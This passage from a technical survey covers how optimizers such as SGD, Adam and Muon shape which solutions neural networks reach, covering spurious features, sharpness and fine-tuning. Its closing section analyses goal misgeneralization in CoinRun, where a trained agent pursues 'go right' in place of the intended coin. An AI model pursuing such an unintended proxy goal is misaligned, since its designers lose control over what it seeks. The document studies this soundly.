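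Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, tested how this applies to spurious features. In most experiments, they trained networks using SGD with a constant learning rate and no weight decay until the networks classified every training example correctly. They were therefore comparing solutions that all fit the training data exactly.

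The spurious feature matched the label in 97.5% of the training examples for Colored MNIST and Double MNIST. For MNIST-CIFAR, it matched in 90%, or 75% for the fully connected network, which otherwise did poorly on this task. The rest were conflicting examples, in which the spurious feature pointed to the wrong label. In the test data, the spurious feature was unrelated to the label. Test accuracy generally rose with the learning rate, but how much depended heavily on the architecture. The table gives the lowest and highest test accuracy across all the learning rates tested.

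| Dataset | Core feature | Spurious feature | Network | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Shape of the digit | Color | Fully connected | 72.7% | 76.1% |
| Colored MNIST | Shape of the digit | Color | ResNet18 | 68.3% | 91.5% |
| Colored MNIST | Shape of the digit | Color | ResNet50 | 55.7% | 86.4% |
| Double MNIST | Left digit | Brighter right digit | ResNet50 | 42.0% | 95.7% |
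| MNIST-CIFAR | Photograph | Digit | Fully connected | 35.2% | 35.4% |
| MNIST-CIFAR | Photograph | Digit | ResNet18 | 26.2% | 47.5% |

The choice of learning rate changed ResNet18's accuracy on Colored MNIST by 23 percentage points. The gap between SGD and Adam in Vasudeva and colleagues' colored-patch test was smaller, at 19 points, although the two tasks differ. The ranges exclude rates at which training diverged or accuracy collapsed, so larger rates helped only up to a point.

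Barsbey and colleagues propose that a network first learns the easier, spurious feature and so misclassifies examples that conflict with it, and that a large learning rate makes these mistakes more confident because the weights and output scores grow quickly. When the scores are multiplied by $k$, the cross-entropy loss on a misclassified example grows roughly in proportion to $k$, while the loss on a correctly classified one shrinks exponentially.

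Suppose a network gets 90 examples in a batch of 100 right and 10 wrong. If the correct class is ahead by a score of 1 in the first group and behind by 1 in the second, the 10 mistakes account for 32% of the total loss. If all the scores become five times as large, the mistakes account for 99%. The updates then mostly correct the mistakes, which weakens the network's reliance on the spurious feature. At a small learning rate this effect is weaker, and the network can keep using the spurious feature while memorizing the exceptions.

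In line with this account, test accuracy correlated very strongly with the peak share of the loss that came from conflicting examples during training. But Barsbey and colleagues did not vary this share independently of the learning rate, so the correlation does not prove that the share caused the improvement. The mechanism also requires conflicting examples. The digit-and-pixel task had none at default settings, because both features predicted every training label, so this account gives no reason to expect a large rate to favor the digit.

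Puli and colleagues (2023) had suggested another explanation, that large rates keep a network from approaching the maximum-margin solution and make its margins more equal across examples. If so, the average losses on conflicting and ordinary examples should be closer together at large rates. Barsbey and colleagues found the losses closer at small rates on both Colored MNIST and Double MNIST, although the difference on Colored MNIST was slight.

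In both this work and the branching experiment, a larger learning rate shifted training toward atypical examples, though for different reasons. Whether this helps depends on the examples. In Colored MNIST, a network can learn from them that shape matters more than color. In the branching experiment, some of them were mislabeled, and a network learns nothing useful by fitting those sooner.

Barsbey and colleagues also found that larger learning rates improved accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and they attribute part of the gain to less reliance on hidden spurious features. They estimated how much each pixel contributed to a prediction and found that networks trained at larger rates depended less on image backgrounds. This evidence is indirect, since nobody has labeled the spurious features in these datasets. The effect arises early in training: on CIFAR-10, a run that started at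 a rate of 0.1 and dropped to 0.001 by step 1,000 had almost the full benefit of the larger rate.

### Whether flat minima generalize better

A large learning rate also limits sharpness, so flatness might explain why large rates help. Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) looks for flat regions directly, by computing each update from the gradient at a nearby point where the loss is higher. In a separate comparison with ResNet18, Barsbey and colleagues tried a variant of SAM that adjusts for the size of each weight. Its best accuracy on Colored MNIST was 91.0%, close to the 92.2% they reached by tuning the learning rate. On MNIST-CIFAR, its best was 34.1%, compared with 47.5% from tuning the learning rate, so flatness alone does not seem to account for the benefit. The benefit is not unique to the learning rate, since tuning the batch size or the momentum also gave over 46% on MNIST-CIFAR.

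*Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) divides the usual argument for flatness into two assumptions. The first is that gradient descent tends to find minima with a large volume, which are flat. The theorems on label noise support something similar under restricted conditions. The second, more disputed assumption is that flat minima generalize better. The intuition is that the loss on new data resembles a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, so a point at the bottom of a wide valley still has a low loss after the shift, but a point at the bottom of a narrow one does not.

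Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that most measures of flatness depend on how one writes the network's parameters. In the two-weight model with output $ab$ and target 1, the exact fits $(1,1)$ and $(10,0.1)$ compute the same function, but the first has a sharpness of 2 and the second about 100. Rescaling units in the same way can make any exact fit of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp without changing its predictions.

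Good generalization therefore doesn't require low sharpness in the ordinary sense. Sharpness and generalization could still be correlated among the networks that training produces. For example, gradient flow from small positive weights would end near $(1,1)$, not at $(10,0.1)$.

A common response is to measure sharpness relative to the size of the weights. The adaptive sharpness of Kwon and colleagues (2021) allows each weight to change only in proportion to its current size:

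$$S_\rho(w)=\max_{|\delta_i|\le\rho|w_i|}\;L(w+\delta)-L(w).$$

With $\rho=0.1$, each weight can change by at most 10%. The product $ab$ can then rise to 1.21 from either $(1,1)$ or $(10,0.1)$, which raises the loss $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ by 0.022. Dinh and colleagues' rescaling therefore does not change adaptive sharpness. If each weight could instead change by a fixed 0.1, the loss could rise by 0.022 from $(1,1)$ but by 0.52 from $(10,0.1)$.

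### A large comparison of trained models

Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023), in *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, tested whether adaptive sharpness predicts test error. Multiplying a classifier's output scores by a positive constant can change its sharpness without changing its predicted labels, so they measured sharpness both with and without normalizing the scores. They looked for a strong correlation with test error, and for the weaker pattern that the flattest models generalize well even if some sharper ones do too.

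| Models | Relationship between sharpness and test error |
|---|---|
| 56 Vision Transformers trained on ImageNet | Correlation near zero or negative, on ordinary and altered test images |
| 72 versions of CLIP, an image model pretrained on a much larger dataset, almost all of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | No useful prediction on ImageNet; flatter models did worse on sketches and other unfamiliar kinds of image |
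| 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned with different random seeds | Correlation of at most 0.04, even on a test where error ranged from 45% to 95% |
| 200 ResNets and 200 Vision Transformers trained on CIFAR-10, keeping those with at most 1% training error | Strong correlation among ResNets with the same data augmentation, but weak or negative overall |

The experiments supported neither pattern. The CIFAR-10 runs are the most relevant to how training chooses among exact fits, because the other models may not have fitted their training data exactly. Even in the CIFAR-10 runs, some Vision Transformers with the same test error differed tenfold in sharpness.

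Among CIFAR-10 networks trained with the same augmentation, larger learning rates did give flatter solutions, as measured by adaptive sharpness. This helps explain why the correlation between sharpness and test error changes sign. Larger rates often improve networks trained from scratch, so the flatter ones tend to generalize better. When CLIP is fine-tuned on ImageNet, larger rates change the pretrained features more. The pretrained features work better on unfamiliar images than the features CLIP learns from ImageNet, so the flatter models do worse on those images. The learning rate affects both sharpness and test error in each case, so a correlation between them need not mean that one causes the other.

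Larger learning rates can work better for fine-tuning. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained transformer on photographs of faces in which hair color was the spurious feature, and larger rates improved accuracy on the group the model classified least accurately. The best rate may depend on whether the pretrained features or the new data are the better guide to later inputs.

Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied linear regression in which each weight is a product of two parameters, where they could calculate what sharpness measures. With standardized, uncorrelated inputs and a suitable scaling, sharpness averaged over random parameter changes equals the sum of the absolute weights, and sharpness under the worst change equals the largest absolute weight. The right measure depends on the data, because a small sum suits problems where few features matter and a small maximum suits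 problems where many features matter about equally. They trained 200 such models on a problem where 90% of the true weights were zero. Average sharpness, the suitable measure for this problem, had a rank correlation of about 0.8 with test loss, but choosing it required knowing that the true weights were sparse.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, trained image classifiers with and without weight decay, data augmentation and SAM. They measured sharpness in two ways that rescaling between layers does not affect. Networks trained with these techniques often ended in sharper minima, yet they generalized better and were more robust to image corruption. Even SAM, which was designed to find flat minima, often produced sharper ones by these measures.

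Flatter minima went with a smaller gap between training and test performance among the networks trained without any of these techniques, but not among those trained with augmentation and SAM. As in the CIFAR-10 comparison, a correlation within one group of networks disappeared or reversed across groups. Augmentation also changes the training data, so some of these networks were solving a harder problem.

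Mason-Williams and colleagues suggest that sharpness partly reflects the complexity of the function a network has to learn. In an artificial two-class task, they moved the classes closer together, which requires a more precise boundary. Sharpness increased even though the networks still classified every new point correctly.

Other evidence supports flatness, and some of it comes from interventions. Mason-Williams and colleagues describe a study by Han and colleagues (2025) of grokking, in which a network memorizes its training data long before it generalizes. When Han and colleagues prevented a scale-corrected measure of sharpness from falling, the network had difficulty leaving the memorization phase. This is stronger evidence than a correlation across trained models, but it concerns one unusual kind of training.

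Theory does not support a general rule either. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) constructs convex learning problems in which flat minima generalize poorly and sharp ones generalize perfectly, and shows that SAM can fail as well. *Flatness and Generalization* (2026) points out that a guarantee covering every minimum whose Hessian trace is below some value becomes vacuous once that value is large enough. A useful guarantee therefore needs a small enough trace or more information about the solution.

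Kwag and colleagues argue that the effect of limiting sharpness depends on which examples dominate the sharpest direction. This could explain the conflicting experiments, because the same limit could improve robustness on one dataset and reduce it on another. If they are right, changing which examples dominate should change which kinds of new input benefit. Their cats-and-dogs runs agree with this prediction, but their theory tracks only one sharpest direction, and their results with five and ten classes suggest that larger problems require tracking several.

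## How much the optimizer matters beside architecture and data

On small tasks, changing the optimizer or the learning rate can shift accuracy on unfamiliar inputs by 20 percentage points or more. But researchers designed most of these tasks to have two competing solutions, so the results don't show how large the effect is in ordinary training. Comparisons of larger models pretrained with different optimizers give a better idea of that. Researchers have also fit networks without gradient descent to see how much the architecture and data contribute on their own.

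### Muon, Adam and SGD on equal training budgets

Ruan and colleagues trained two image classifiers on ImageNet. They trained ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 11 million parameters, for 100 epochs and ViT-S, a Vision Transformer with 22 million parameters, for 300 epochs. They also trained language models with 124 million and 354 million parameters on web text. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimizer and left SGD out of the language comparison because it trains such models poorly.

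They then tested the image models on photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, and the language models on text with typos. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The figures are averages over three random seeds, except for the 354-million-parameter model, which they trained once per optimizer.

| Model and test | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
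| ResNet-18, accuracy on corrupted images | 31.9% | 28.5% | 32.2% |
| ViT-S, accuracy on corrupted images | 49.2% | 54.1% | 55.8% |
| 124 million parameters, perplexity on text with typos | – | 39.7 | 37.9 |
| 354 million parameters, perplexity on text with typos | – | 33.6 | 31.9 |

The best and worst optimizers differed by 3.7 percentage points on ResNet-18, a convolutional network, and by 6.6 on ViT-S, a transformer. Switching from ResNet-18 to ViT-S with the same optimizer added 17 to 26 points. This gain overstates the role of architecture, because ViT-S also had twice the parameters and trained for three times as many epochs. The effect of the optimizer also depended on the architecture, since SGD beat Adam by 3.4 points on ResNet-18 but lost to it by 4.9 on ViT-S.

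To test transfer, Ruan and colleagues froze the image models and trained only a new linear classifier on satellite images, flowers, food or cars. Muon beat the next best optimizer by 0.1 to 1.7 points in all eight comparisons. They also fine-tuned the language models on three sets of instructions, always with Adam. Pretraining with Muon gave perplexities 4 to 12% lower at 124 million parameters and 2 to 3% lower at 354 million.

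All these models had the same training budget, but they did not reach the same training loss. According to the paper, Muon trains nearly twice as fast as Adam or SGD, so a Muon model may have made more progress on the same budget. The measured gaps therefore reflect both training speed and any difference in the kind of solution each optimizer finds.

The paper does prove a difference at equal loss for a linear classifier. The classes come in blocks of $n$, as dog breeds belong to the block of dogs. Each class has one feature of strength $a$ that it shares with its block and one feature of strength $b$ that is its own. Let $u$ be how strongly the trained classifier separates classes within a block, and $v$ how strongly it separates the blocks. Starting from zero, without momentum and with infinitely small steps, the ratio $v/u$ stays constant for both Muon and Adam:

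$$\text{Muon: }\sqrt{1+\frac{a^2n}{b^2}},\qquad\text{Adam: }1+\frac{an}{b}.$$

With $a=b$ and 100 classes per block, the ratios are about 10 and 101. Adam can therefore reach the same loss while separating the breeds less, so its margin is smaller. Gradient descent also has a smaller margin than Muon until the loss becomes extremely small. The proof assumes many blocks with many classes each.

### Equal loss, different performance

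An earlier experiment had shown that language models with nearly the same pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) trained models on artificial text for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, which is above zero because the text is partly random. They trained two transformers with 235 million parameters on sentences from a random grammar, giving one an extra objective meant to harm its performance on later tasks. The losses were 3.204 and 3.206. The ordinary model scored 89.9% on one later task and 49.2% on another, while the model with the extra objective scored 83.1% and 42.3%.

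Accuracy on later tasks also kept rising after the pretraining loss had leveled off. Larger models beat smaller ones with almost the same loss by 2.0 to 6.9 points. But every transformer used AdamW, and producing the worse model took an objective that nobody would use in practice. The experiment shows that models with equal loss can differ, but not that two ordinary optimizers would produce different models.

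Liu and colleagues attributed the continued improvement to drift along the set of lowest-loss solutions. No model can predict random text perfectly, so the gradient noise never disappears. At a solution that predicts the correct probabilities, the covariance of this noise equals the Hessian, so SGD drifts toward solutions where the Hessian has a smaller trace, as it does with label noise. On a third task, the trace was 19.3 for the harmed model and 8.0 for the ordinary one. However, the proof is for SGD, and the models were trained with AdamW, which reduces a different quantity under label noise.

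In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how training distributes its updates among parameters and examples. In small artificial tasks, the effect of the learning rate largely disappeared when they compared runs at the same training loss, but the exponent in Adam's denominator still had a clear effect. On CIFAR-100, a larger exponent lowered the loss on most images but could raise it on the hardest ones.

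The result for the learning rate seems to conflict with the large effects that Barsbey and colleagues found on colored digits, but that result concerns the distribution of updates, whereas they measured reliance on a spurious feature. Their networks could also have had different training losses, even though all of them classified the training examples correctly.

### Fine-tuning can reverse the ranking

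A model with a lower pretraining loss can even do worse after fine-tuning. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, pretrained language models with 30 to 600 million parameters on between 150 million and 154 billion tokens. They did nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs on four datasets. For each pretrained model, they tried many fine-tuning settings and recorded the loss on the new task and the loss on text like the pretraining data, which shows how much the model has forgotten.

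When each optimizer was tuned for the lowest pretraining loss, Muon always reached a lower loss than AdamW. The Muon models also offered the better trade-off between learning and forgetting after pretraining on little data, but the AdamW models overtook them with enough data. On a dataset of mathematical questions, this happened at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter for the smallest models and at only 10 for the largest. The total token counts are much closer, at about 9.6 billion and 6 billion.

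This trend raises a question about the transfer results of Ruan and colleagues, whose language models saw at least twice the standard "Chinchilla" amount of data, or about 40 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 354 million parameters could already be past the point where AdamW takes the lead, though that point also depends on the fine-tuning dataset. Ruan and colleagues measured only performance on the new data, so their results would not show any extra forgetting in the Muon models.

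To explain the reversal, Li and colleagues define a margin-to-spread ratio. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The ratio is the correct token's score minus the average score of the wrong tokens, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong tokens' scores. For example, if the correct token scores 10 and the wrong tokens average 4 with a standard deviation of 2, the ratio is 3.

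Predictions with a larger ratio are more robust to changes in the scores. Suppose we add random noise to every score, with the same standard deviation as the wrong scores. According to a bound in the paper, on average at least 75% of the wrong answers then stay below the correct one if the ratio is 3, and at least 84% if it is 4. In the pretrained models, Muon had the larger ratio at small data budgets and AdamW at large ones.

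The accompanying theorem compares Muon with gradient descent, not AdamW, for a single step from zero in a model that stores facts in one matrix. As the number of facts per dimension grows, the ratio for gradient descent rises above the ratio for Muon and approaches 1.18 times that value. Simulations with many steps showed the same trend. The theorem gives a possible mechanism, but the evidence about AdamW in language models comes from the experiments.

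The choice of optimizer for fine-tuning matters too. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, pretrained two models with 561 million parameters, one with Muon and one with Adam, and fine-tuned each with both optimizers on encyclopedia text. They also tried LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains only a low-rank correction to each matrix. The table gives perplexity as a fraction of its value before fine-tuning.

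| Pretraining | Muon, all weights | Adam, all weights | Muon, LoRA | Adam, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 0.716 | 0.739 | 0.719 | 0.733 |
| Adam | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.723 | 0.721 |

When fine-tuning changed all the weights, keeping the pretraining optimizer worked best. After a switch, the best learning rate was lower, which suggests that updates from a different optimizer disrupt what the model has already learned. LoRA, which limits the updates, narrowed the gap in both cases. Li and colleagues found that switching hurt performance only in models pretrained with AdamW. For models pretrained with Muon, neither fine-tuning optimizer was consistently better.

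Qu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 2-7B, which its developers had pretrained with Adam. After full fine-tuning on mathematics, the model scored 61.7% with Adam and 57.4% with Muon, but with LoRA it scored 59.6% with either optimizer. On programming problems, it scored 35.6% with Adam and 34.4% with Muon after full fine-tuning, and 27.9% and 29.5% with LoRA. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA changed the programming score several times as much as switching optimizers did.

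### Designing optimizers for the solutions they reach

Pascanu and colleagues propose that researchers use such differences deliberately, by designing optimizers to produce properties such as sparse weights or resistance to forgetting, even if those optimizers are somewhat slower.

Pascanu and colleagues' main example concerns forgetting. They trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in turn, each with the pixels shuffled in a different order. They started every optimizer from the same initial weights and tuned each one's settings separately. Shampoo had the best average test accuracy over the three versions, ahead of SGD and AdamW. Shampoo multiplies the gradient by matrices estimated from earlier gradients, so unlike Adam it can account for how changes in different parameters interact.

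In another test, a two-layer network learned the digits two at a time, with one epoch for each pair. After training with Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate did not help. After training with Shampoo, it had also lost accuracy on earlier pairs, but not all of it. The paper uses these small experiments to illustrate its position.

The hidden representations learned with Shampoo had a lower effective rank, and Pascanu and colleagues argue that using fewer directions for one task leaves more room for the next. Ruan and colleagues observed a higher effective rank with Muon and link it to better transfer. Neither group varied the rank by itself, so it is unclear whether rank explains either advantage.

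One objection to this program is that changing the model's parameterization can have the same effect as changing the optimizer. Suppose a positive weight is written as $\theta=\phi^\alpha$ and gradient descent runs on $\phi$. In the limit of small steps, the weight follows

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=-\alpha^2\,\theta^{\,2-2/\alpha}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}.$$

An optimizer that multiplies each gradient by this power of the weight would follow the same path without any change to the model. With $\alpha=2$, this is the gradient flow on square roots that favored a sparse solution in the two-weight regression. One could credit that preference to the architecture or to the optimizer. Pascanu and colleagues accept this but reply that changing the optimizer is sometimes more practical. Someone who fine-tunes a large pretrained model usually can't change its architecture.

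### Fitting networks without gradient descent

According to the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022), researchers believe that implicit bias is a key reason why networks generalize. *Towards Understanding Generalization of Deep Learning* (2017) had already objected that work on SGD's implicit regularization explained only small differences between solutions that were already good. An alternative explanation is that most exact fits generalize well, or at least that good ones occupy most of the volume of the zero-loss set. Any method that finds an exact fit would then probably find a good one.

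The most direct test, guess-and-check, redraws all the parameters at random until the network fits the training data. In the two-weight regression, suppose we draw both weights from a standard normal distribution and keep only pairs with $w_1+2w_2$ very close to 5. The kept pairs are centered on $(1,2)$. Their predictions at $(2,-1)$ have a mean of 0, which is also what gradient descent from zero predicts, and a standard deviation of 2.24.

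If we instead write the weights as $w_1=u_1^2$ and $w_2=u_2^2$, and draw $u_1$ and $u_2$ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.3, the average prediction among the kept pairs is about −2.0, close to the −2.5 of gradient flow from a tiny start. Both sets of random draws use the same data and no optimizer, so the difference between their averages comes entirely from how we wrote the model and drew its parameters.

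In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) applied guess-and-check to neural networks and found test accuracy comparable to SGD's on small training sets. The method is impractical for large training sets because random draws rarely fit them. If a random network were equally likely to produce any two-class labeling, it would fit 10 examples about once in 1,000 draws and 30 examples about once in a billion. Real networks produce simple labelings more often than that, but the number of draws needed still rises steeply with the number of examples.

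In *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) avoided most of this computation by using a mathematical approximation to estimate the probabilities for random sampling. Among networks that fit the training data, they compared how likely random sampling was to produce a given set of test predictions with how often SGD produced the same set. The two probabilities were strongly correlated. They concluded that networks generalize well mainly because the architecture is biased toward simple functions, and that the optimizer and its settings account for smaller differences.

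Later work found a case where gradient descent has a clear advantage over random sampling. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, compared randomly sampled and SGD-trained networks that fitted small training sets perfectly. Making the networks wider improved generalization with SGD but not with random sampling. Making them deeper worsened generalization with both methods, which suggests that the architecture is the cause.

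In matrix completion, a wider model can make random sampling worse. Suppose a 2×2 table has known entries 1, 2 and 2 and a missing entry $x$, and each entry of the model is a sum of $k$ products of random numbers, divided by $\sqrt k$. With $k=1$, the matrix has rank one, so every random draw that fits the known entries has $x=4$. With a very large $k$, the four entries behave like independent random numbers, so fitting three of them gives no information about the fourth, and the predictions for $x$ average 0. Even at this width, gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization predicts 4.

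*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that in matrix factorization, random sampling generalizes worse as width grows. The debate is still open, since *Deep lifts* (2026) claims in its subtitle that neural networks can generalize "even with the dumbest optimizer".

In *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without batch noise, using the gradient over the full training set at each step. They matched the test accuracy of ordinary SGD, but to do so they had to change the training procedure and add an explicit penalty on the size of the gradient. Networks can therefore generalize well without batch noise, but because the penalty favors some solutions over others, the result doesn't show that any exact fit would generalize well.

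### Typical inputs and unfamiliar ones

The studies of random sampling mostly measured accuracy on test data that resembled the training data. On such data, two networks can differ in an important way and still score nearly the same. Suppose they disagree only on images in which shape and color indicate different labels. If 1% of the test images are like this, the networks' accuracies can differ by at most one percentage point. If half the images are like this when the networks are in use, the gap can reach 50 points.

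Architecture and data can therefore determine most of a network's test accuracy while the optimizer substantially affects its behavior on unfamiliar inputs. In the regression example, gradient descent predicts 0 and sign descent predicts 1.67. Both predictions are typical of random exact fits, so we could not have known which of the two to expect from which predictions are common among those fits.

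The comparisons of larger models give only modest support to this view. On corrupted images, the optimizer changed accuracy by a few points, much less than in the tasks with a spurious feature. Those models also had different training losses, so a preference among solutions may not explain even this whole gap. The optimizer's effect also depends on the architecture and data. The better of SGD and Adam differed between the two image architectures, and the better of Muon and AdamW changed as the amount of pretraining data grew.

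A small version of the colored-digit task would allow a more direct test. Guess-and-check is feasible with a dozen training images, so one could count how often randomly drawn networks that fit those images exactly follow the color when it conflicts with the shape. If they do so as often as networks trained with SGD, the architecture and the data are enough to explain the reliance on color. If networks trained with SGD or Adam follow the color at a clearly different rate, the optimizer causes the difference.

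## From optimizer bias to a forecast of the learned objective

Whether a network follows color or shape is a matter of single outputs. Forecasting what a system will pursue takes more. Someone who starts from a known bias of the optimizer has to establish four things:

1. The conditions under which researchers proved or measured the bias hold in the real training run.
2. The bias singles out one solution, or a group of solutions that behave alike.
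3. The property that the bias gives this solution's parameters determines its behavior on new inputs.
4. That behavior amounts to one objective rather than another.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) provides a case to try this on. Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a system acts and training makes the actions that led to reward more likely. They trained an agent on 100,000 levels of the video game CoinRun, where a character starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. In these levels the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and touching it ended the level, so "reach the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places after training, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. They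 call this goal misgeneralization because the agent kept its skills but used them for a goal its designers had not intended.

### Whether the theorems apply to the run

Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agent, a deep convolutional network, with Adam on random batches at a listed learning rate of 0.0005. The theorems showing that Adam maximizes a fixed margin require gradients computed on all the data when the network is deep, and most require a decaying learning rate. At a constant learning rate, Adam doesn't maximize the margin under any fixed norm, even for a deep linear network.

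There was also no exact fit to select, because the training objective included a small bonus for keeping the agent's actions random. This made it suboptimal to put all the probability on one action, so earning full reward in every level was not the same as reaching zero loss.

The training data also changed as the agent learned. It played for 256 steps in each of many parallel games, trained on that experience three times, and then played again with its updated weights. The theorems assume a fixed set of examples, but here the weights affected which examples came next. An optimizer could thus also influence the goal by leading the agent to different experiences. In CoinRun, those experiences could not have shown whether the goal was the coin or the end of the level, because the coin was at the end of every training level.

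Large language model pretraining also violates other assumptions of the theorems. It uses most passages only once, so the model has no fixed set of examples to fit exactly, and the randomness of text keeps the loss above zero.

Weight decay and the learning-rate schedule change the limit that the theorems describe. With a weight decay of 0.1 and a constant learning rate of 0.0003, AdamW shrinks the contribution of any past update by a factor of $e$ about every 33,000 steps, whereas the margin proofs assume that updates accumulate without decay. If the learning rate instead falls linearly from 0.0003 to zero over 100,000 steps, the learning rates sum to 15, but the proofs assume an infinite sum. Training also stops when the budget runs out, which can be long before the weights approach their limiting direction.

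Fine-tuning for several passes over a small dataset comes closer to an exact fit, but it starts from large pretrained weights, whereas the results on low-rank bias assume weights near zero. When developers follow fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, the training data again depend on the model, as in CoinRun.

The optimizer can still matter. SGD, Adam and Muon gave different results on tasks with spurious features, although those runs also violated the theorems' conditions. But the theorems alone do not cover large models, so a forecast for one needs support from experiments that resemble its training.

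### Which goal a margin or a rank favors

Even if the theorems applied, a large margin, low rank or low sharpness would not in itself favor either goal. To predict which goal the network learns, one would have to compute the relevant quantity on the training frames for two networks, one that seeks the coin and one that goes right.

A model with five weights illustrates such a comparison. Four of its inputs are each $1$ if the coin is to the right and $-1$ if it is to the left, and the fifth is always $3$. The model goes right if the weighted sum of the inputs is positive and left if it is negative. In training the coin is always to the right, so every frame is $(1,1,1,1,3)$ and the correct action is to go right. With weights $(1,1,1,1,0)$ the model goes toward the coin, and with weights $(0,0,0,0,1)$ it goes right wherever the coin is.

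| Quantity on the training frame | Coin weights | Right weights | Goal it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean margin | 2 | 3 | Go right |
| Maximum-coordinate margin | 4 | 3 | Reach the coin |
| Sharpness of the logistic loss at a score of 3 | 0.59 | 0.59 | Neither |
| Trace of the Hessian for squared loss, target 3, weights written as $u_i^2-v_i^2$ | 12 | 36 | Reach the coin |

Training usually ends at a mixture of the two. Gradient descent from zero moves along $(1,1,1,1,3)$. On a frame with the coin to the left, these weights give a score of $-4+9=5$, and the model goes right. Sign descent moves along $(1,1,1,1,1)$, which gives $-4+3=-1$, and the model turns left toward the coin. Here, changing only the optimizer changes the goal that the behavior suggests. The two optimizers disagree only when the constant input is between 2 and 4. If it were 5, both models would go right, and if it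 were 1, both would go toward the coin.

In a similar model, rank doesn't distinguish going right from following the coin. The model's scores for stepping left and right form a table, with one row for coins on the right and one for coins on the left. Training determines the first row, for example $(-1,1)$. The second row is $(-1,1)$ for going right and $(1,-1)$ for following the coin. Both tables have rank one and the same nuclear norm. Among tables with this first row, the one with the smallest nuclear norm has zeros in the second row, which corresponds to neither goal.

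In a real network, hidden layers might break this tie, because a network that always goes right doesn't need to encode the coin's position. But a network can also keep a cue it hardly uses, as in the digit-and-pixel task.

The five-weight model was easy to analyze because we had a list of its inputs and their sizes, but we have no such list for a network trained on pixels. The architecture affects how strongly the coin and the direction of travel influence training, and in the digit-and-pixel experiment, changing the strength of one cue reversed which optimizer did better.

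Data that contradicts the bias can also override it. If we add one frame to the five-weight model's training data, with the coin to the left and "left" as the correct action, the maximum-margin weights become proportional to $(1,1,1,1,0)$ in both norms, so both optimizers converge to the solution that follows the coin. The agents in CoinRun were nearly as easy to correct. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, agents sought it far more reliably. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

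Another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, which had to find a piece of cheese in a maze, relied on its proxy for longer. It kept using the upper right corner as a guide until the cheese could be almost anywhere in a fairly large region around that corner. A forecast based on the optimizer therefore has to state how much contrary data it should take to change the predicted goal.

### From a property of the weights to a goal

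A model's weights determine all its outputs, but a theorem about optimizer bias gives only a property of those weights, such as a large margin on the training frames. That property was enough to predict how the five-weight model treats new inputs, because only one direction has the largest margin, but it was not enough for the two-neuron ReLU network, where the label of a new input depended on a weight that training had never changed. An agent that has never seen a coin behind it could have similar weights, which affect its behavior only in the new levels.

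The CoinRun agents behaved consistently across several random seeds, so chance differences in the initial weights probably did not determine whether they pursued the coin or the right-hand side. But an agent that ran past the coin could have been trying either to go right or to reach the wall at the end. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it continued through it.

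The network had a second output, the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to frames where the agent was touching the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. Both parts used the same convolutional layers, and Adam trained both on the same experience, yet the part that chooses actions had learned "go right" and the critic had learned "reach the wall". Such a network has no single goal for an optimizer's bias to determine, so a forecast has to specify which output it concerns and what training rewarded that output for.

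Even a simple success rate can mislead about what an agent has learned to seek. In another replication, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained with the coin always at the right got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had been moved. A baseline that only cycled through rightward moves and jumps got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than seeking coins.

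Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal criterion. Let $\tau$ be the path that a system takes through its environment. They compute its probability $p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)$ under a mixture of agents with different goals, and its probability $p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$ under a mixture of fixed rules that turn observations into actions. Goal misgeneralization occurs if reward is low in the new environment and $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$. The probability of each goal $R$ then follows from Bayes' rule:

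$$\eta(R\mid\tau)\propto p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta(R).$$

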